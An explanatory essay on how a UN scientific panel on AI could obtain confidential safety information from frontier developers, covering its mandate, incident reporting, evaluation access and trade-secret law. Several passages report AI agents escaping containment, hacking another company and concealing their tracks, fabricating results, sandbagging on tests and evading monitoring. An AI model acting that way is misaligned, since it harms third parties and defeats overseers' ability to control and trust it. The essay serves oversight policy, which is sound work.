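# How a UN body monitoring AI risk could obtain confidential information from AI developers

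## The UN panel on AI and the limits of its mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for the member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025. Its members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments or employers. The Panel reviews existing research, but much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems is held only by the companies that build them, and the Panel has no power to compel them to share it.

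Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. General-purpose means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and, when it runs as an "agent", carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. From here on, "developer" means a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that frontier models come out of a few laboratories in the United States or China.

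In November 2023, the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which assigned these companies "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about harmful capabilities, which left each company much room to judge what to disclose. Several governments have since set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. Their official names vary, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Singapore's institute helps to develop evaluation tools and common practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* (2026).

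### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

The plan for a panel predates the resolution. In a speech that the United Nations published in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that his advisory body on AI called for global governance of the technology in 2023, and that the Global Digital Compact, which member states agreed in September 2024, supplied the Panel's mandate. The UN General Assembly settled the details the following summer in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. About half of its twelve operative paragraphs bear on what the Panel can learn from developers.

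Under paragraph 1(a), the Panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This covers reading, comparing and weighing what others have found, but does not obviously cover producing new evidence, for instance by testing a model. Because the paragraph refers to "existing" rather than "published" research, the Panel could argue that its mandate allows it to analyse an unpublished internal study volunteered by a developer. However, the wording gives nobody a reason to volunteer such information.

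Under the same paragraph, the Panel produces one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. The Panel may therefore report that developers withhold a certain kind of data, but recommending that states pass a law to obtain it would be hard to reconcile with "non-prescriptive". The briefs let the Panel publish more quickly, and it released the first on 21 September 2026. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the reports. Even the annual report is fast by the standards of such bodies, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years to complete an assessment.

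Paragraph 1(c) of the resolution comes closest to giving the Panel a way to obtain inside knowledge. It allows the Panel to set up working groups and says it "may also consult informally with external experts", who could include a developer's safety researchers. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reported that when the first brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs & safety institutes" to engage with the Panel. But an expert can decline to answer, an employer can forbid the conversation, and the Panel has no agreed way to record what it hears or to keep it secret.

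The Assembly confined the Panel to "the non-military domain" in the preamble. The exclusion is wider than it looks, because a general-purpose model that can find software weaknesses for a bank can also find them for an army. A developer that sells to armed forces could refuse to answer questions about military uses on this ground alone.

Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General is to draw the Panel's secretariat support from across the UN system, "within existing resources and mandates". Handling confidential material requires secure premises, vetted staff and lawyers, and the Assembly provided no new money for these. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

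The resolution does not give the Panel the power to request information from companies or states, and it does not require anyone to answer a request. It has no rules on receiving or storing confidential information, restricting who sees it or punishing leaks. The Assembly could not have required companies to answer, because its resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. It could have invited member states to supply information, or set rules for how the Panel should protect what it received, but did neither.

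The Panel can repair some of this alone. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. The Assembly named no one to write the UN Panel's rules, and Oweke concludes that the task falls to the Panel's bureau, made up of two co-chairs (the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio) and up to three vice-chairs. The bureau could adopt a confidentiality policy without anyone else's approval. A developer's lawyers would probably still regard the policy as a promise by 40 people who meet mostly online and could not be penalised for breaking it.

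### How the mandate narrowed in drafting

Negotiators began with a more ambitious mandate for the Panel. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised consultations with member states in January and February of that year, would have given the Panel horizon scanning, "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" and the right to initiate some research. The first full text, the "zero draft", followed on 19 March. The second revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* already had most of the final wording, and the fourth, from July, was close to the text the Assembly adopted in August.

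| | Elements paper (February) | Zero draft (March) | Second revision | Fourth revision and final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts, risks | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Opportunities, risks, impacts | Opportunities, risks, impacts |
| Kind of work | Assessments, horizon scanning, early warnings, research on capacity-building gaps | Assessments, "undertaking analysis" | Synthesis and analysis of existing research | Synthesis and analysis of existing research |
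| Output | Assessment at least yearly, briefs as needed | "Timely and adaptive outputs", including an annual report | One annual report, including thematic briefs | One annual report, including thematic briefs |
| Outside experts | May take part in specific areas | May engage with working groups | No clause | Informal consultation |
| Support | A secretariat within the UN | A secretariat drawing on three UN bodies | Support within existing resources | Support within existing resources |
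| Later review | Possible | Certain | Certain | Possible |

Two of these changes matter most for confidential information. The negotiators removed "capabilities" from the list of subjects, and what an unreleased model can do is among the things outsiders are least able to find out for themselves. They also removed early warning, which a body cannot provide if it has to wait for others to publish the evidence. Both would have supported an argument for a clause on obtaining company data, but neither the elements paper nor the zero draft had one.

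Business groups had asked for a narrower text. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents companies worldwide, wanted "a clear reference that the Panel does not conduct new research". Under its proposed wording, the Panel would collate information from other bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the AI safety institutes. The ICC also wanted intellectual property on the agenda. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology and telecommunications companies, inserted the phrase "building on existing research" in the paragraph on the Panel's task and a similar phrase in the paragraph on its outputs.

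The words "existing research" then appeared in the second revision. This sequence does not prove that the lobbyists caused the change, and governments had their own reasons to keep the mandate small. According to Oweke, states disagreed mainly over how much influence governments should have on the Panel. Developing countries wanted a modest link through which states could give it guidance, as well as a larger say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The states could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. Keeping the Panel independent of large technology companies, however, had wide support.

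Both business groups also asked for private-sector experts on the Panel, arguing that much of the expertise is in companies. Such experts would help, because someone who has run safety tests at a developer knows which questions to ask and which published figures to distrust. However, employees normally owe their employer confidentiality, so the Panel would gain their judgement but not their employer's confidential documents.

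Three Oxford researchers, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), proposed a way to get more information from companies without compulsion. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government. Four working groups would sit under the committee, including one on AI capabilities and risks with the British AI safety institute as vice-chair. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Companies would sit on a separate, standing industry advisory council that met at least three times a year. Each working group could also include up to three specialists with industry ties.

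Morse and colleagues reasoned that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and may share more of it through a regular process than through occasional requests. That is plausible, but they offer no case in which such a council obtained information a company wanted to keep confidential, and their scheme contains no confidentiality rules either. Its main advantage over the final text is that companies would know whom they were dealing with and would meet the same people again. The Assembly adopted neither the state council nor the industry council.

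### Four functions and the information each needs

Whether a UN body should have confidential information depends on its job, and participants in this debate often conflate four different jobs.

Assessing published evidence means gathering what researchers, companies and governments have published, judging its quality and reporting where it agrees. This requires skilled readers but no access to confidential information. However, the assessment leaves out anything its sources chose not to publish.

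To track risks continuously, a monitoring body needs current, comparable information from every developer on how many serious incidents have occurred, how the newest models performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how people misuse those models. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused grave harm, or escaped its operator's control. Companies keep much of this information confidential, but the body could receive a good deal of it as counts and summaries.

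Verifying a claim means checking whether a particular statement is true, such as a developer's statement that a model falls below some danger threshold. A summary from the developer cannot settle the question, because the developer's account is what is being checked. The verifier needs evidence that the developer cannot secretly manipulate, such as original logs or the chance to run its own tests on the model. It may not need to take this evidence away, since a yes-or-no answer can be enough.

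Enforcing a rule means finding that a company broke it and imposing a consequence. The enforcer needs a binding rule, the legal power to demand evidence, and evidence strong enough to withstand the company's challenge in court.

An episode from the summer of 2026 shows how much the four differ. In July, as CNA reported, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. In September OpenAI confirmed that software built on its models had targeted another website before the July attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A body that assesses published evidence can cite all these disclosures. A monitoring body would want to have known about the earlier OpenAI case well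 before September, and to know whether other developers had break-ins they didn't disclose. A verifier would want the agents' logs, to check whether OpenAI's account of them is complete. An enforcer would have to identify the rule that OpenAI broke.

A monitor may need a little data from every developer all the time, while a verifier needs deep access to one thing for a week, so the need for data does not simply grow from the first job to the last. An arrangement that suits a monitor can be useless for a verifier, and vice versa.

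The UN Panel does the first job. It can also issue a brief at any time, which moves it some way towards the second, but it can draw only on information that is public when it writes. The horizon scanning and early warnings in the elements paper would have formally made the Panel a monitoring body, but would not have given it a supply of data. Resolution 79/325 does not address verification or enforcement.

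### The calls of late 2026

The summer's incidents brought new demands for international oversight. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 first signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Thirty-two states had signed by 20 November, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

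Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. The absence of the United States and China matters most for access to developers' information, since most developers are American or Chinese companies and answer first to those governments.

The leaders made three demands, each partly about information. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". And they want UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

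The proposal goes well past the Panel's mandate when measured against the four functions. Shared incident reporting is monitoring, and the proposed institution would also have a part in verification, though how large a part is hard to say. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But to "enable" verification could also mean something much lighter, such as approving test methods that national institutes then apply. The leaders did not say who decides which evaluators are qualified, or how much access is sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, as CNA recalled, which would be one generous reading of sufficient access. The appeal is not binding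 and sets no thresholds.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that the plan would waste time. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the European Union and the US government could hold the leading companies to account today under existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He is right that treaties are slow, but his remedy would not by itself inform anyone at the UN, because a national authority can pass on what it learns through enforcement only if a rule allows it.

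The second call came from the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He said the framework should include common approaches to testing, "basic transparency requirements" and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another.

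This closely resembles the Norwegian–Finnish appeal, but the two differ on who would do the overseeing. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders have a new international institution in mind. Gill described the Bridgetown framework more modestly three days before the summit: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said in the Global Issues report, and countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres also told the summit that he was not assuming a single model for every country, and spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). On that reading, the independent overseers would mostly be national bodies following a shared pattern, and a UN body might or might not receive their findings. Like the Panel, the summit left out military AI.

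The Bridgetown call has no list of state signatories to compare with the other text's. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal by the hosts and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Developers have signed a third text, the Paris Call for AI Security. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles.

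A year after the summit, in November 2027, the General Assembly will be two months into its eighty-second session, during which it may also rewrite the UN Panel's terms of reference. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will not be Secretary-General then to press for either.

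## What developers know and outsiders do not

A UN official who asks a developer for "safety data" might mean the model itself, its test scores or the private chats of millions of users. The official would learn very different things from each, and some would do far more damage than others if leaked. Developers also have different reasons for withholding each, so the terms of any sharing arrangement depend on the kind of information.

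### Eight kinds of private information

Developers withhold information because it has commercial value, because an attacker could use it, because it concerns identifiable people, or because it is embarrassing. Several of these reasons often apply to the same file. Companies are unlikely to admit that they are withholding information because it is embarrassing, so outsiders can find it hard to tell when this is the real reason behind a commercial or security claim.

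The last column of the table gives the least revealing form in which each kind of information would still answer the risk question.

| Kind of information | Risk question | Why developers withhold it | Least revealing form that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and design | Does the model have abilities or tendencies that ordinary tests miss? | Commercial value, security | Results of agreed tests on the developer's own computers |
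| Training data | Did the model learn from dangerous material, or from the answers to its tests? | Commercial value, privacy, embarrassment | Yes-or-no answers to searches for specific material |
| Computing use | Is a much larger model on the way? | Commercial value | Notice that a training run has passed a set size |
| Internal test results | How close is the model to a dangerous ability? | Commercial value, security, embarrassment | Pass or fail against a stated threshold, with the test conditions |
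| Unreleased models and their internal use | What can the strongest existing model do, and what may it do unsupervised? | Commercial value, security | Whether a stronger model than the public ones exists, its results on set tests, and its permissions |
| Incident records | How often does control fail, and why? | Embarrassment, security, privacy | Counts by severity, with a short standard description of each case |
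| User conversations | How do people misuse the model or come to harm? | Privacy, commercial value | Rates by country and type of use, without very small groups |
| Safety and security practices | Do the safeguards work, and could someone steal the weights? | Security, embarrassment | An outside auditor's findings against a list of controls |

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would want them more than anything else in the table. A UN body has almost no use for a copy, because it wants to know how the model behaves, and someone can find that out on the developer's own machines. Holding and running a copy would also require secure storage and expensive computers.

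Outsiders know most about computing power, since buildings full of chips are hard to hide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in its first report that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Such estimates don't show what a company is training on its chips.

If a model's training data included the published answers to a test, the model may have memorised them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle new problems. To check for this, a monitoring body only needs to know whether the test questions were in the data. Finding out why a model misbehaved can require much more information, because the cause may lie in the tasks and rewards the developer used in training.

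A brief answer about safety practices can be true and still mislead. In June 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it monitored its agents, and nobody would have learned from this that the monitoring was failing to detect an attack in preparation. An auditor has to test a safeguard as well as confirm that it exists.

### Models in use before release

Companies use their strongest models internally before the public hears of them. According to the Panel, AI already writes most of developers' new code. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that 95 per cent of the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The agents also lacked the type of safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini,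 2026). Tests of the products on sale at the time would have revealed little about this risk, because the internal model and its safeguards were different.

The best evidence across companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Risk Report, which it describes as the first industry-wide assessment of misalignment in agents that developers use internally. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by fabricating results or escaping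 a test environment.

Four competitors voluntarily showed unreleased models to the same outsider. The count of 44 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran and for how long. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will also find more of it, so ranking developers by number of incidents alone would penalise the most careful one.

### Black-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer can. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and train it further.

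Black-box tests are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous. If the model breaks into a well-defended test system, it has that ability, and inspecting its internals could not change that conclusion. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator may have prompted it poorly, a safety filter may have blocked the answer, or the model might have succeeded with more time and better tools. The Panel also warned that models may recognise when they are being tested and could temporarily lower their performance, either on human instruction or on their own.

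White-box access lets the evaluator train the model further on a dangerous task, which can make it less likely to refuse and bring out abilities it did not show before. The evaluator can also train a classifier, a small program that reads the model's activations and predicts, for example, whether the model is being honest. The Panel noted that outsiders can independently assess such classifiers on closed models only if trusted evaluators get deeper access. It cited *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues.

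White-box access doesn't prove that a model is safe. Researchers cannot yet determine a model's intentions from its weights, and a classifier that works on one model may fail on another. But an evaluator who has tried and failed to draw out a dangerous ability through training has much better grounds for concluding that the model lacks it than one who has only asked the model questions.

Real arrangements often fall somewhere in between. An evaluator might get a version of the model without its safety filters, or permission to read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Access can also consist of records alone. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside experts investigating serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, whether an agent would have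 behaved even worse in other circumstances. Someone has to run the model again under changed conditions to find out, because logs only record what it did.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so every researcher already has white-box access to it. Outsiders may still lack the training data, and nobody keeps central records of how people use such a model.

### The information gaps in the Panel's first report

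The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, found that companies know far more than society about whether frontier models are safe. Developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessors apply common standards. Without such assessors, it wrote, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

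The Panel credited this point to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a separate scientific review. It cited the same review for what it calls the evidence dilemma, in which governments must either decide before the science is clear or wait for evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to act. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, is the review's first author, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

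The Panel also reported that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but that each company sets the level itself and no outside body verifies the result.

The Panel reported that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that no provider publishes figures that would allow a comparison across platforms. Developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. The Panel may not prescribe policy, but it came close to asking for company data when it added that the economic and social effects of AI will stay hard to measure unless developers give national statistical systems more access.

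The Panel ended with examples of areas where it could not draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons. Company data would help with some of these. The examples did not include unpublished incidents or unreleased models, and the Panel had no way of knowing that the OpenAI case was already under way. Jackson and Ford recount that an internal OpenAI team noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, and that another team found related evidence on 27 June, four days before the Panel's launch.

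### The September brief and its sources

The Panel discussed the case in its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". The Panel lists disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research as its evidence, but does not list an inspection of its own.

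The companies released information in stages. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so the next day. Executives at other AI companies pressed for details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face published its analysis on 29 July, and OpenAI published its own on 26 August. The Panel's brief came out 26 days later. The Panel could hardly have published it much earlier, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about what had happened on its own systems.

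Forlini found that Hugging Face's report contains code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost all text and leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's records are the most important evidence from outside OpenAI, but they cover only what reached Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw chains of thought. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices and had six days in all. OpenAI set the scope. Forlini gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July,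 and Jackson and Ford give it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first weeks.

The three researchers had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that this AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI provided a much more complete dataset only towards the end. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that the team's understanding of what the agents were after then changed greatly. More data might have changed that understanding again.

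METR therefore interpreted the evidence independently, but OpenAI chose which evidence METR saw. The Panel relied on OpenAI's disclosures and METR's report, so its account of events inside OpenAI comes almost entirely from records that OpenAI selected.

With those sources, the Panel could not check whether the transcripts were representative, or whether the agents did anything important outside the period that METR studied. It also could not learn how the unreleased model would behave in a new test. METR's team had no access to that model, and OpenAI has since quarantined it.

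Outsiders also lack information about the damage to OpenAI's own computers. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued that this part of the incident is probably more important for understanding its severity. METR's investigation did not cover it, and the chapter on it in OpenAI's technical report is less than two pages long.

Some of the Panel's findings are still well supported. OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose interests differ, agree that the break-in happened and that OpenAI's agents did it. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* also quotes the Panel as writing that the incident "exposed failures in several layers at once", including monitoring and response. OpenAI is the main source for those failures, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged missing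 several warning signs. A company has little reason to invent failures that reflect badly on it, though OpenAI may have left worse ones undisclosed.

The Panel's statements about the agents' motives are less well supported. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the Panel for writing that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. They argue that a chain of thought is only plausible text and should not count as evidence of intention. The Panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. The objection still has some force, because the evidence for these motives is text that the agents wrote and that another AI helped to interpret, and METR could not rerun the main model to check whether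 the stated reasons drove its behaviour.

Tucker and colleagues complain more broadly that the Panel treated a failure of corporate conduct as a technical problem with the model. Testing the two views requires different confidential records. METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but agent transcripts contain little of what an investigator would want to know to judge the company: who saw the warnings in May and June, what they decided, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the tests.

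### Three test questions

A monitoring body would want to use confidential information to answer specific questions. Three of these questions differ so much in what they require that a way of obtaining information may work for one and fail for the others.

Outsiders do not know whether a developer has had serious incidents that it has not published. It would be enough for the developer to report the number in a stated period, even if it is zero, and say briefly how severe each one was, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether the cause has been fixed. The developer need not share technical details of the attack. All developers have to count incidents by the same definition, since METR's 44 cases include faked results, which few people would put in the same category as a break-in at another company. The UN body also needs answers from every developer because, as the Panel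 observed, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

A developer's report of zero incidents is the hardest answer to trust, because the developer may not have detected the incidents it had. On 18 July 2026, OpenAI could have said in good faith that it knew of no attack by its agents on another company. The attack on Hugging Face had already happened, but OpenAI's monitoring had not yet traced it. Hugging Face could at least report the attack itself, whereas an incident confined to a developer's own network would have no outside victim to report it. A report of zero incidents therefore means little unless the developer shows that its monitoring covers internal systems and works, and someone independent examines a sample of the records.

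The capability question is whether a developer's strongest unreleased model crosses a stated danger threshold, such as the ability to break into a typical company's network without human help. Someone has to write the threshold down before the test, precisely enough that two evaluators would agree on the result. A sufficient answer includes a dated yes or no for an identified model, the test conditions (the tools and time the model had, and whether its safeguards were off), and some evidence that the company has no stronger model.

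One successful run in front of a witness may be enough to show that a model has a particular ability. To show that a model lacks it, evaluators have to demonstrate that they tried hard to bring the ability out and looked for signs that the model was holding back, which usually requires white-box access or something close to it. Either finding also goes out of date quickly, because the developer may finish a stronger model the following month.

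The third question, about usage, is how often people in a given country use a model in a given harmful way. The Panel mentions a possible example, an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile-money platforms in local languages. A sufficient answer would be a rate, such as how many of every 100,000 conversations in Kenya in one month helped with this kind of fraud. The company would also provide its definition of fraud, its method for assigning conversations to countries, and an estimate of the error. It would not have to share names or transcripts.

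The error estimate is essential because harmful uses are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations involves the fraud, and that the developer's classifier catches every case but also flags 1 in 1,000 innocent conversations. Out of 10 million conversations, it will flag 1,000 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so the reported rate will be about eleven times too high. A classifier that works well in English might miss most of the fraud in Swahili, so the developer would have to measure the error separately for each language used in the country. Even perfect figures from every developer would leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines, because developers can't see that use.

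## Commercial secrecy: what the law protects and what it allows

A developer that declines to answer a UN body's questions will probably say the information is a trade secret, and sometimes that will be true. But trade-secret law mostly gives companies remedies against people who steal or leak their secrets. It gives them no general right to refuse a public body's questions, and it lets them share a secret with outsiders without losing legal protection for it.

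### What counts as a trade secret

Most countries take their definition from Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual-property agreement of the World Trade Organization. Under the WTO text, information has to meet three conditions:

- It is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
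- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under Article 39, states must let the holder of such information stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote extends this to third parties who knew that someone had broken a confidence, or were grossly negligent in not knowing. A developer that hands over a file voluntarily has consented, so it cannot complain under that article about a recipient who keeps to the agreed terms.

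The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has the same three conditions almost word for word. Its preamble gives "commercial value" a broad meaning that includes information whose leak would probably harm the company's business or financial interests. US federal law is stricter, because the information must get its value from being unknown to other people who could profit from learning or using it.

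Even so, the definition covers far more than model weights. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, by the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025), lists training data, system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Hattingh adds that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and would lose its lead by revealing it.

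Courts expect a company claiming a trade secret to identify it. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, PPC Land (2026) reported, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. An appeals court heard arguments from xAI on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

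OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret. A developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how. This matters for a monitoring body because most of the information it needs is similarly general.

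### Exceptions for authorities and whistleblowers

The EU directive leaves intact any European or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, and the rules under which those authorities may publish what they receive. Acquiring a secret is lawful whenever European or national law requires or allows it, although the authority is still bound by its own duties of confidentiality. A UN body isn't a European or national authority, so it would need the developer's consent or a law that named it as a recipient.

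US criminal law has a similar gap. The U.S. Code's *Title 18* punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. It exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government, but not by international organisations. This doesn't prevent a developer from authorising a transfer, but it would worry an employee who was thinking of sending files to the UN body without permission.

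That employee would also lack the main American protection for whistleblowers. According to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the immunity covers people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The European exception is wider. It protects someone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to serve the general public interest, and it doesn't specify who must receive the information. But a model can fail a safety test without anyone having done wrong, so a European employee could not rely on the exception to share every result a UN body wants.

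### Information that is confidential for other reasons

Developers and their lawyers often put other kinds of confidential information under the heading of trade secrets.

Security-sensitive details need protection whether or not a competitor would pay for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a model's safeguards, which outsiders could bypass more easily if they knew how the safeguards worked. A promise of confidentiality gives less protection here, because it does not bind a hacker who breaks into the UN's computers. The recipient needs good security or should not hold the details at all. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists cybersecurity and trade secrets as separate grounds for redacting a public document.

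Disclosing some information would harm only a developer's reputation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, treat this risk separately from risks to intellectual property and security. They argue that publishing only summaries would reduce the reputational risk but could not prevent a regulator from disliking what it learns. Bucknall and colleagues mention that a developer may also keep its training data secret to make copyright claims harder to bring.

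A developer could argue that embarrassing information, such as news of a failed test, is a trade secret because a rival would use it in its sales pitch. The European preamble would give that argument some support. I expect it to be weaker under the American wording, since the rival learns nothing it can use to build its own products.

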